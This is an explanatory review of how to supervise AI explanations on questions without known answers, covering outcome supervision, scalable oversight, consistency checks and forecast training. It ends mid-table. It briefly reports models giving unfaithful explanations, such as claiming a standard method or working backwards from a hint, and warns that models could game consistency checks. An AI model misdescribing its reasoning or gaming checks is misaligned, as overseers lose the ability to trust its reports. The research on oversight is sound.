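# Supervising explanations for tasks where nobody knows the right answer

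## Why explanations are hard to supervise without an answer key

A rationale is the written explanation that a person or an AI model gives for an answer, a forecast or a recommendation. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, want rationales because writing out intermediate steps tends to make a model's answers more accurate, and because following the steps can help a reader decide whether to rely on the answer. Supervising rationales means telling good ones from bad ones, either to grade a model or to train it. Most supervision relies on a gold label, which is a trusted correct answer, and counts a rationale as good if it reaches that answer. Forecasts, attempts to solve open research problems, ethical advice and judgements beyond human skill have no gold label when the supervisor needs one. Researchers disagree about what could replace it.

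### The recipe where answers exist

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues set out a simple form of the usual recipe. They started with a six-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of reasoning, and a large set of questions with answers but no rationales. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for every question. The researchers discarded each rationale that led to a wrong answer, trained the original model on the rest, and repeated the loop with the improved model until scores stopped rising. For questions the model got wrong, they added a second pass called "rationalization". They gave the model the right answer as a hint, had it write a rationale leading to that answer, and then deleted the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%,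 about level with a model thirty times its size and 12.5 points above a baseline trained to predict answers directly.

Filtering of this kind is a simple case of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. In STaR the reward is 1 if the model's final answer ŷ matches the gold label y, and 0 otherwise. Training therefore pushes up the expected number of matches over the question set:

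J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)]

The reward does not depend on what the rationale says. Training relies instead on an assumption, stated by Zelikman and colleagues, that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. Rewarding a rationale by its final answer is called outcome supervision, and rewarding it by the quality of its steps, whatever the answer, is called process supervision. Outcome supervision has since become a standard part of training, typically in domains such as mathematics and code where a program can check the answer (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the approach as strongest on tasks with a checkable reward.

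Even when there is an answer key, a right answer is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. CommonsenseQA offers five options per question, so a blind guess accompanied by a plausible rationale will pass a filter for correct answers one time in five. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2025) introduces a method called CREST to catch some of these bad rationales. The model writes sixteen rationales for a question, then uses each one to answer follow-up questions that ask whether each option is correct. A rationale that supports option B for good reasons should also help the model rule out the other options. CREST drops the rationales that fail too many follow-ups, then trains the model to prefer those that pass more.

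On ReClor, a set of logic problems from American graduate admissions tests, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on every right-answer rationale scored 64.4%. Filtering by follow-ups raised the score to 66.1%, and the preference stage raised it to 69.5%. The best earlier method that Lee and colleagues compared scored 67.8%. On CommonsenseQA, keeping only the rationales that passed every follow-up, 42% of those generated, gave a better model than keeping all that reached the right answer. The gains are modest, and the same model scored 77.4% when trained on ReClor answers without rationales. But the gains do show that the answer filter was letting through rationales that made the model worse. CREST still needs an answer key, because it marks the follow-ups with the same gold labels, and Lee and colleagues tried it only on multiple-choice questions.

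Models can reach right answers through unsound reasoning, and how often they do depends on the model and the threshold for soundness. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models and found that 50 to 69% of the correct answers rested on reasoning below its threshold. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that stronger models trained on final answers also often write invalid proofs and often accept invalid proofs as sound. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding right answers also favours right reasoning on the training questions, though with no guarantee elsewhere. These findings are compatible because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, so the reward improves reasoning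 on average but still lets many individual failures through. That improvement depends entirely on having an answer key.

### Four properties of an explanation

Explanations are hard to supervise partly because people praise them for four different things. An explanation is correct if its conclusion and factual claims are true. It is valid if the conclusion follows from the steps. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced the model's answer, and persuasive if it convinces the reader.

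Suppose a model reduces the fraction 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes. The answer is correct, but the argument is invalid, because the same step would wrongly turn 16/63 into 1/3. The model's explanation is faithful if it reports striking out the sixes. If the model instead writes that it divided the top and bottom by 16, it gives a valid argument that would persuade any teacher but misdescribes how it got the answer.

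A model's explanation can differ from how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal computations of the company's model Claude. To add 36 and 59, Claude ran two paths in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one. When they gave it a hint about the answer to a calculation too hard for it, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. STaR's rationalization pass trains a model on steps produced by working backwards from a given answer.

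Outcome supervision does not directly reward faithful reasoning, and Yu and colleagues measured the effect. They cut a model's reasoning short at every point and recorded how much the probability of its final answer changed. If the probability barely changes, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning. They also deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. If the second model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning was complete enough to stand alone. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model with outcome supervision on 40 tasks, the reasoning became less important to the answer on 19 tasks and less sufficient for the second model on 17. Adding both measures to the reward reversed these declines without reducing accuracy. Neither measure requires a gold label, so both can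 be used on questions nobody has answered, but a model could score well on both and still be wrong.

Explanations can remain persuasive even when the answers they support are wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red-herring passage. The passage cut the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the responses' explanation quality, coherence and consistency held up. Without an answer key, a grader could detect the drop only by finding the faults in arguments that read as well as before.

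### Ways for the answer to be missing

When a model makes a forecast, the supervisor's main difficulty is that the answer arrives late. For example, if a model gives a 70% chance of a recession next year and explains why, the supervisor has to wait to find out whether one happens.

In open research, nobody knows the answer yet or when it will be found. *UQ* (2025) tested models on unsolved questions by running their answers through an automated validator, then looking for experts to check the ones that passed. Answers to 144 questions passed. People managed to check 91 of them and judged ten correct. Newer models would presumably do better, but what matters for supervision is the gap between passing the validator and being right. Supervisors can sometimes still catch errors without knowing the answer. As Shao and colleagues point out, people can find faults in a proof without a reference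 solution.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call a question conceptual when it has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolving it. Their main examples are philosophical questions about ethics, free will and the nature of consciousness. Normative questions, about what someone ought to do, also count. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith contrasts conceptual research with fields where a number either goes up or does not, and with ordinary empirical science, which has a good record of evaluating its own results. Conceptual research is checked mainly by people thinking about it, which Carlsmith regards as a comparatively weak check.

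Finally, people may see the right answer and not recognise it because the task exceeds their skill. But they can still supervise a system more skilled than they are if they can check the result. Leike (2023) observed in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a chess program far beyond any human player is easy to supervise because anyone can see who won. Leike's example of the opposite was economic policy, where even institutions may have no good way to work out which option was best.

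The chess case suggests that whether a task has an answer key is separate from how easily people can judge the output. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for describing how easily outputs can be judged. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an output meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably identify pictures of buses, though nobody can state precisely what makes a picture a picture of a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. The paper gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves, without supporting evidence.

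Under this scheme, an unproved theorem is crisp even though it has no answer key. Much research judgement has no answer key and is also hard to supervise, and this combination does the most harm in training. If a developer rewards a model for human approval where that approval is systematically wrong, the remaining errors will tend to be those reviewers miss, and more feedback of the same kind cannot correct them.

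### Testing a method of supervision

All this makes it hard to test whether a proposed method works. According to Leike, a test task should come from real use, be too hard for people to evaluate directly, and have a known answer to mark against. These criteria conflict, because real tasks that are too hard to evaluate generally have no known answer. Researchers therefore use stand-in tasks, whose answers someone knows but withholds from the method being tested. They run the method as they would on a question with no known answer, then mark it against the withheld answers.

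One way to build such a task is to plant a subtle flaw in a real model response, so that the experimenters know what is wrong with it, and then show reviewers at random either the original or the altered version. Leike recommended this method in a workshop talk and credited it to another participant. If reviewers with some form of assistance find the planted flaw more often than reviewers without it, the assistance helps. A member of Leike's audience raised the good objection that a reviewer (or an AI assistant) might learn to detect tampering instead of error.

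Another design hides expert answers from non-experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops it from a proposal called sandwiching, so named because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, without help from specialists or the specialist literature, and the experts mark the result only at the end. "Scalable oversight" means supervision that keeps working on systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. In the trial run, existing answer labels took the place of the experts, and participants chatted with an unreliable model about multiple-choice questions. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did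 unaided.

The trial was small, with 100 questions and five participants for each of two tasks. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant per task from the results for doing too well without help, which suggests how narrow the range of ability is between a judge who cannot do the task and one who needs no help. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who describe software in ordinary language and cannot reliably check the result. As Leike noted, the design is limited to tasks for which there are experts to trust.

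Bowkis and colleagues add finished research projects to the stand-ins for questions without known answers. The results of these projects came out after a model's training data ends, so the model cannot have read the conclusions. But every stand-in has a known answer, and researchers disagree about whether success on them carries over to questions without one.

The remaining option is to use real questions and wait for events. Forecasters have well-developed tools for the marking. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that of all the events given an 80% chance, about 80% happen. Calibration alone is cheap: someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated and never helps anyone decide about an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards telling the days apart. It is the squared gap between each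 forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, averaged over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and the rain forecaster averages 0.21. Forecasters also cannot improve their expected score by reporting a probability they do not believe. Someone who believes the probability is q and announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. However, the Brier score grades the rationale behind a forecast only indirectly, through outcomes. Any single outcome is a noisy measure of the rationale's quality.

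### Five views of what can stand in for the answer

Proposals for supervising explanations without a key fall into five groups.

- Consistency: a supervisor can ask a model logically related questions and check whether the answers could all be true together, since a contradiction proves an error somewhere even if nobody knows where.
- Predictive success: an explanation deserves trust to the extent that it helps someone forecast things that later become observable.
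- Scored reasoning: human or model judges can mark the steps of an argument against a rubric, a written list of criteria, without knowing whether the conclusion is right.
- Disagreement among experts: where competent people differ, the pattern of their differences carries information that a single forced label would destroy.
- Weaker judges: people or smaller models can supervise a more capable model, either by training it on their imperfect judgements or by ruling on a debate between two models that argue opposite sides.

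## The case for testing explanations for consistency

Supporters of consistency testing accept that a supervisor may never find out whether a very capable model's answer is correct, but the supervisor can still notice when two of its answers cannot both be correct. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the example of a model that forecasts a 50% chance of Argentina winning the football World Cup. Nobody can check that forecast in advance. But a team has to survive the group stage to win the tournament, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If the model answers 40%, at least one forecast is wrong, and the supervisor can tell this without knowing how good Argentina is.

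In general, the supervisor picks a set of questions x₁, …, xₙ that stand in some relation P which a person can verify, and works out a relation Q that the unknown true answers y₁, …, yₙ must then satisfy:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

The check is to ask the model the questions and see whether its answers satisfy Q. A single failure proves an error, but passing is only weak evidence that the answers are correct.

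A rationale gives the supervisor more to test than a bare answer does, because each claim in it implies answers to other questions. CREST tests rationales this way using follow-up questions and gold labels, while consistency checks work without gold labels by comparing the model's answers only with one another.

### Contradictions in chess, forecasting and law

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source chess program that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). People cannot check these ratings directly, but even a beginner knows that some pairs of positions should get equivalent ratings. Rotating or mirroring a position that has no pawns or castling rights doesn't change either player's chances, and neither does playing the only legal move.

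The researchers ran Leela on 200,000 pawnless positions and 400,000 positions from a database of games. Rotating or mirroring the board changed its rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, by more than 0.25 in 0.6% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Playing a forced move changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of positions. Serious failures were rare, but they could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move, then cut the estimate to 0% after that move was played. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling.

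Language models contradicted themselves far more often when they made forecasts. The researchers wrote 380 forecasting questions with related variants and tested two OpenAI models on them, GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation should add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
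| Paraphrases of a question should get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of records and running totals should move in one direction over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The percentages are the shares of question sets with a strong violation. By asking the identical question four times, the researchers found that randomness in the models' output accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. The stronger model did better on the simple checks but hardly better on Bayes' rule, so the researchers thought more complex checks might keep exposing errors as models improve.

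For legal decisions, the researchers tested a classifier that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its verdict, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, and for ten versions of each suspect with an altered criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the real suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. A supervisor can tell that something is wrong with these decisions without knowing who deserves bail.

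### Putting a price on a contradiction

Fluri and colleagues measured failures differently for each kind of consistency check, which made it hard to tell whether a bad paraphrase failure was worse than a bad negation failure. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) instead measured all failures by how much money a trader could make from the contradictory forecasts, whatever the outcome.

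Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability to each of two events that cannot both happen, such as a Democratic and a Republican victory in the same presidential election. Treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A trader sells the forecaster one ticket on each event and collects 1.20. At most one ticket pays out, so the trader keeps at least 0.20. Economists call such a guaranteed profit arbitrage.

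If the forecaster's prices never moved, the trader could repeat the bet and earn without limit. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market whose prices respond to trades. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p₀ to p earns ln p − ln p₀ if the claim proves true and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) if it proves false. This payment rule is a logarithmic score. Like the Brier score, it rewards people for reporting the probability they believe.

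Now let the forecaster give probability a to a claim and b to its negation. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which are consistent. Adding the earnings on both gives:

Profit if the claim is true: 2 ln p − ln[a(1 − b)]

Profit if the claim is false: 2 ln(1 − p) − ln[(1 − a)b]

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the trader guarantees the most by choosing the p that makes them equal. That happens when

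p / (1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b)

Substituting this p into either line gives the guaranteed profit:

V = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

With a = b = 0.6, each square root is about 0.49, the trader sets p at 0.5, and the profit is about 0.04. The profit is zero only when b = 1 − a.

Using logarithms gives errors near 0 and 1 more weight. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but the first yields a profit of 0.010 and the second 0.057. The larger figure for the second pair seems right, because that forecaster gave the same event an 11% chance in one answer and a 1% chance in the other. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01. Their second measure, which they call frequentist, compares the forecasts with those of an imaginary forecaster who estimates each probability by sampling possible futures. It measures how many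 standard deviations the contradiction is from zero.

### Which contradictions go with bad forecasts

A consistency score can be computed immediately, whereas a Brier score can't be computed until the outcomes are known. If the two are correlated, a supervisor can use the first as an early estimate of the second. Paleka and colleagues tested this on questions that had already resolved, 242 from prediction markets and 1,000 written from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They built about a dozen forecasters from different language models, some of which reasoned in writing before answering. Each forecaster answered the questions in a related set separately.

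For each of the ten checks, the table lists the correlation across forecasters between average arbitrage profit and Brier score. A positive number means forecasters who contradicted themselves more tended to forecast worse.

| Check | Condition on the probabilities | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
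| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) lies between P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or 0, if higher) and the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies between the larger of P(A) and P(B) and their sum (or 1, if lower) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
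| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) equals the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks correlate with accuracy on both the market and the news questions. Negation and paraphrase, the easiest checks to run, correlate with it only on the market questions, and "or" does not correlate with it on either set. The correlations also depend on the measure. With the frequentist measure, the correlation for all ten checks together rises to 0.85 on market questions and 0.66 on news questions, and the correlation for expected evidence rises from 0.20 to 0.77 on market questions.

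With only a dozen or so forecasters, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.6 before it is unlikely to be chance, so most of the smaller figures could be noise. The correlations could also reflect general ability, since better models tend to be better at everything. The researchers compared the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on a test of college-level knowledge and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The correlations are clearly higher for the conditional checks, but not for negation, so the conditional checks probably measure something more specific than general ability.

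A model could be good at reasoning and still be inconsistent. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the strongest reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from prediction markets and 52% of those from news.

### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistent forecasters tend to be inaccurate, making a forecaster consistent might make it more accurate. The trader's price p makes this easy to test, because it is a consistent forecast derived from two inconsistent ones. Paleka and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4o mini, answer a question and its negation, then replaced its forecast with p. They repeated this up to four times, feeding the repaired forecasts back in.

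The repair reduced the contradiction it targeted but did not make forecasts more accurate. On news questions, the average negation profit fell from 0.036 to 0.004, while the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. The average profit on the conditional check, which was the best guide to accuracy, more than doubled. Repairing paraphrase contradictions improved the Brier score to about 0.175, and repairing expected-evidence contradictions improved it to about 0.172, but the researchers did not consider the gains reliable. The paraphrase repair amounts to averaging two forecasts of the same event, and averaging often helps forecasters whether or not they contradict themselves.

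Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer it together with the original. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

These repairs use only the numbers. When the forecasts for a question and its negation disagree, the formula adjusts both equally, although one may rest on much better reasoning. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used the forecasts' rationales to resolve such disagreements. They had a version of GPT-5.1 with access to news searches answer each question along with automatically generated related questions, such as its negation and possible alternatives. A second, smaller model then read all the forecasts and their rationales and revised the forecasts.

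On 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, the revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and cut each kind of contradiction by 82 to 90%. Using arithmetic alone to make the original forecasts consistent removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When the researchers withheld the reasoning from the second model, its revisions improved the score by only 2.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reasoning, which evidently contained information about which of the conflicting forecasts to trust. Yuan and colleagues trained the second model partly on how earlier questions had turned out, so this is not yet a method for questions without answers.

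### Dutch books against current models

A list of ten checks can miss contradictions. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti solves this problem for any fixed set of events. A set of probabilities fits some possible probability distribution if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against it, meaning a combination of bets that makes the forecaster lose whatever happens. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the theorem to evaluate and train language models, and points out that if the best possible Dutch book against a set of answers earns nothing, no further test of those answers can find an inconsistency.

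In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran such a test on 15 models. They showed each model sixty days of returns on an unnamed stock and divided the next day's return into four ranges. From these ranges they formed all 14 events that were neither impossible nor certain, and asked about each one in a separate session. They then used a linear program to find the bets with the highest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

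In one example, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to either of these happening. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so a trader who buys a third of a ticket on each and sells a third of a ticket on the combination makes 0.011 whatever happens. This number also measures how far the forecasts are from consistency, because any repair has to move at least one of them by 0.011 or more.

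Average profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral Small 3.2 consistent would require changing at least one of its 14 probabilities by about 20 percentage points on a typical day. Brier scores covered a much narrower range, from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This strongly supports using consistency as a guide to accuracy, though the result comes from a single type of question, and some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training. The consistency score also distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models with statistical confidence, while the Brier score distinguished only 32.

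In further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, the number of contradictions depended on how the questions were asked, so a supervisor could easily get a misleading result. Questions that linked two stocks or several days produced more contradictions than separate questions did. Irrelevant remarks also produced more contradictions. A note such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" significantly increased the guaranteed profit, and a few such notes increased it about tenfold. When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. A supervisor looking for contradictions should therefore ask the questions in separate sessions, as different users would.

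Because the method doesn't require known outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, several times higher than for next-day returns.

### The Martingale Score

All these checks compare a model's final answers. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, instead look for a kind of inconsistency within the reasoning. Someone who expects that thinking longer will make them more confident in a claim should already be more confident in it. For a rational reasoner, then, the starting belief gives no clue to the direction in which further thought will move it. Probability theorists call this the martingale property. If b is the starting belief and Δb is the change that reasoning produces, then for every value p

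E[Δb | b = p] = 0

To test the property, He and colleagues collect many reasoning records and fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It is zero for a rational reasoner, whose changes in belief average zero whatever the starting belief and so can't be correlated with it. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, so reasoning entrenches the model's initial belief.

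Suppose a model reasons about three questions, and its belief moves from 0.3 to 0.2 on the first, stays at 0.5 on the second and moves from 0.7 to 0.8 on the third. The changes are −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the starting beliefs differ from their average by −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The slope of change against starting belief is the sum of the products of these pairs divided by the sum of the squared differences, which is 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5. This means that the change increases by 0.05 for every extra 0.1 of starting belief.

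The experiments covered six models and three kinds of question: forecasts from the platforms Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. The researchers gave them no special instructions, told them to be critical of their first opinion, or told them to argue only for that opinion. GPT-4o, a separate model, read the reasoning and estimated the probability that the claim was true after each step.

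When models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each score is the slope for a single step, and the effect compounds over multiple steps. If two starting beliefs are 0.20 apart and the slope stays at 0.037, the expected gap grows to 0.29 after ten steps.

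Instructions made little difference to average scores. Telling models to argue only for their first opinion gave an average of 0.082, compared with 0.075 for no instruction and 0.072 for telling them to be critical, and the margins of error overlap. In a fuller statistical analysis, the one-sided instruction increased entrenchment, while telling models to be critical had no detectable effect. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, was the least prone to entrenchment, and the other models did not clearly differ. Debate reduced entrenchment overall, and none of its scores on forecasts differed significantly from zero. On paper decisions, though, debate scored higher than step-by-step reasoning in 13 of 18 comparisons.

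On forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. Step-by-step setups with a score near zero did slightly better than answering 50% to everything, and those with a score around 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues could not establish the same link for paper decisions, which they attribute to conference decisions being a noisy ground truth. Contested opinions have no outcomes to check the score against. The score therefore has the least support on the subjects where a supervisor without an answer key would most want to use it.

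The test also assumes that the starting beliefs are calibrated. In the worked example, suppose that events starting at 0.7 happen 80% of the time and those starting at 0.3 happen 20% of the time. The model's first guesses were then too close to 50%, and its reasoning corrected them, improving the expected Brier score on those questions from 0.17 to 0.16. The Martingale Score would still be 0.5. The link with worse Brier scores suggests that such corrections were not the main explanation in forecasting, but nobody can rule them out as the main explanation for contested opinions.

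Errors in measuring the starting belief matter as well. If the judge model happens to read a starting belief as too high, the next reading will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have retreated from its opinion. Random noise of this kind therefore pushes the slope down. If a share λ of the variation in the measured starting beliefs is real and the rest is independent noise, the measured slope is, on average,

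λ(1 + β₁) − 1

With 10% noise, a perfectly rational reasoner would score −0.10, and the model in the worked example would score 0.35 instead of 0.5. Less than 4% noise would reduce an average slope of 0.037 to zero. Noise therefore makes the positive scores that He and colleagues found more likely to understate entrenchment than to overstate it.

Systematic errors can do the opposite. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 to two claims, but opens cautiously and states its view plainly only at the end. A judge might read 0.4 and 0.6 at first, then 0.3 and 0.7. The slope would be 1, even though the model's beliefs never changed. This could happen with GPT-4o as the judge, because the instructions ask it for its own probability as an outside observer, which may differ from the tested model's. He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's readings with those of other judges and found correlations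 of 0.75 to 0.78 for three other models and 0.72 and 0.88 for two people. That is good agreement, but judges would also agree if they all mistook caution for doubt.

### Explanations that are coherent and false

The obvious objection to all these tests is that a coherent explanation can be false. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No Dutch book can be made against this forecaster. Paleka and colleagues note that someone who answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. The Martingale Score has the same weakness, since a model whose beliefs never change gets the ideal score of zero.

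Defenders of consistency testing concede the point, but reply that a set of answers can't all be right unless they are consistent, so a failure is informative even if a pass is not. They add that the checks cost very little. The study by He and colleagues cost $1,500 in total. Paleka and colleagues estimated that repairing a forecast with all ten checks would take 49 calls to a language model, or about two cents per question with a small model. Expert review of an explanation costs far more, so it makes sense to run the consistency checks first and have experts review only the explanations that pass.

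The reply is sound, but it supports only a modest role for consistency tests. Strict filtering would have discarded more than half of o1-mini's answers to paired questions, many of them presumably close to the truth. The correlations are better evidence for ranking forecasters by how badly they contradict themselves than for rejecting any single forecast. The Martingale Score can't be used to reject a single explanation, because it is computed over a batch.

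A filter also loses value once developers train models to pass it. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better. Their own repaired forecasts satisfied the checks but were no more accurate. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself could also settle on the same wrong answer each time. The team suggests having a second model devise new checks that the first is likely to fail. Consistency is more reassuring when it comes from training for something else. For example, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training on resolved forecasts reduced arbitrage violations by 15% overall, although consistency on negation got worse.

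Every consistency check depends on someone knowing how the questions are related. In chess and probability, the rules determine this. It is harder in ordinary language, where Fluri and colleagues had to check by hand that paraphrases described the same event. In ethics, people often disagree about whether two cases are alike in the relevant respects, so a model's different answers may be inconsistent or may reflect a distinction that the supervisor missed.

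## The case for judging explanations by what they predict

Supporters of predictive testing want to judge explanations by how well they predict events their authors have not seen. Anyone can write an explanation that fits what has already happened, but predicting unseen events is much harder unless the explanation captures something about how the world works. Predictions can also reveal errors that consistency checks miss. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% can pass every consistency check, but stock prices will soon show that the forecast is wrong. Supervisors therefore don't need to know the right answer when an explanation is written, because they can check its predictions against later events.

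A supervisor can judge an explanation by scoring the forecast that comes with it, or by giving the explanation to a separate reader and scoring the reader's forecasts. Nearly all the experiments so far use the first method.

### Training on outcomes

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recipe. It trains Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, on yes-or-no questions about future events. Training on each question has four steps.

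1. The model reads the question and news published before a cutoff date. It writes four separate rationales, each ending in a probability p.
2. A second model, which can read later news but never sees the forecasts, establishes whether the event happened.
3. Each rationale earns the log score of its probability, which is ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not. The best possible score is 0.
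4. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score. It then makes the model more likely to write rationales that scored above the average and less likely to write those that scored below it.

The fourth step compares four rationales written from the same information, so an unexpected outcome that lowers all four scores does not count against any of them. The adjustment applies to every word of a rationale, even though nobody has marked any of its reasoning steps as good or bad.

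Suppose the four rationales end in forecasts of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event's true chance is 60%. The table shows each forecast's score relative to the group average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | +0.41 | +0.02 |
| 60% | −0.06 | +0.19 | +0.04 |
| 70% | +0.09 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| 80% | +0.22 | −0.50 | −0.07 |

The 60% forecast gets the highest reward on average, but on any one question a forecast at one end of the range gets the most.

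The training set contained 5,120 questions with forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025. Turtel and colleagues used events that had already happened, but only ones that resolved after the model's training data ended, and they withheld the later news from the model. They then tested the model on 500 questions from the same automated process and 293 that people had written for Metaculus, all with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. Calibration error, in the last two columns below, is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

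| Forecaster | Brier score, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, Metaculus | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.229 | 0.186 |
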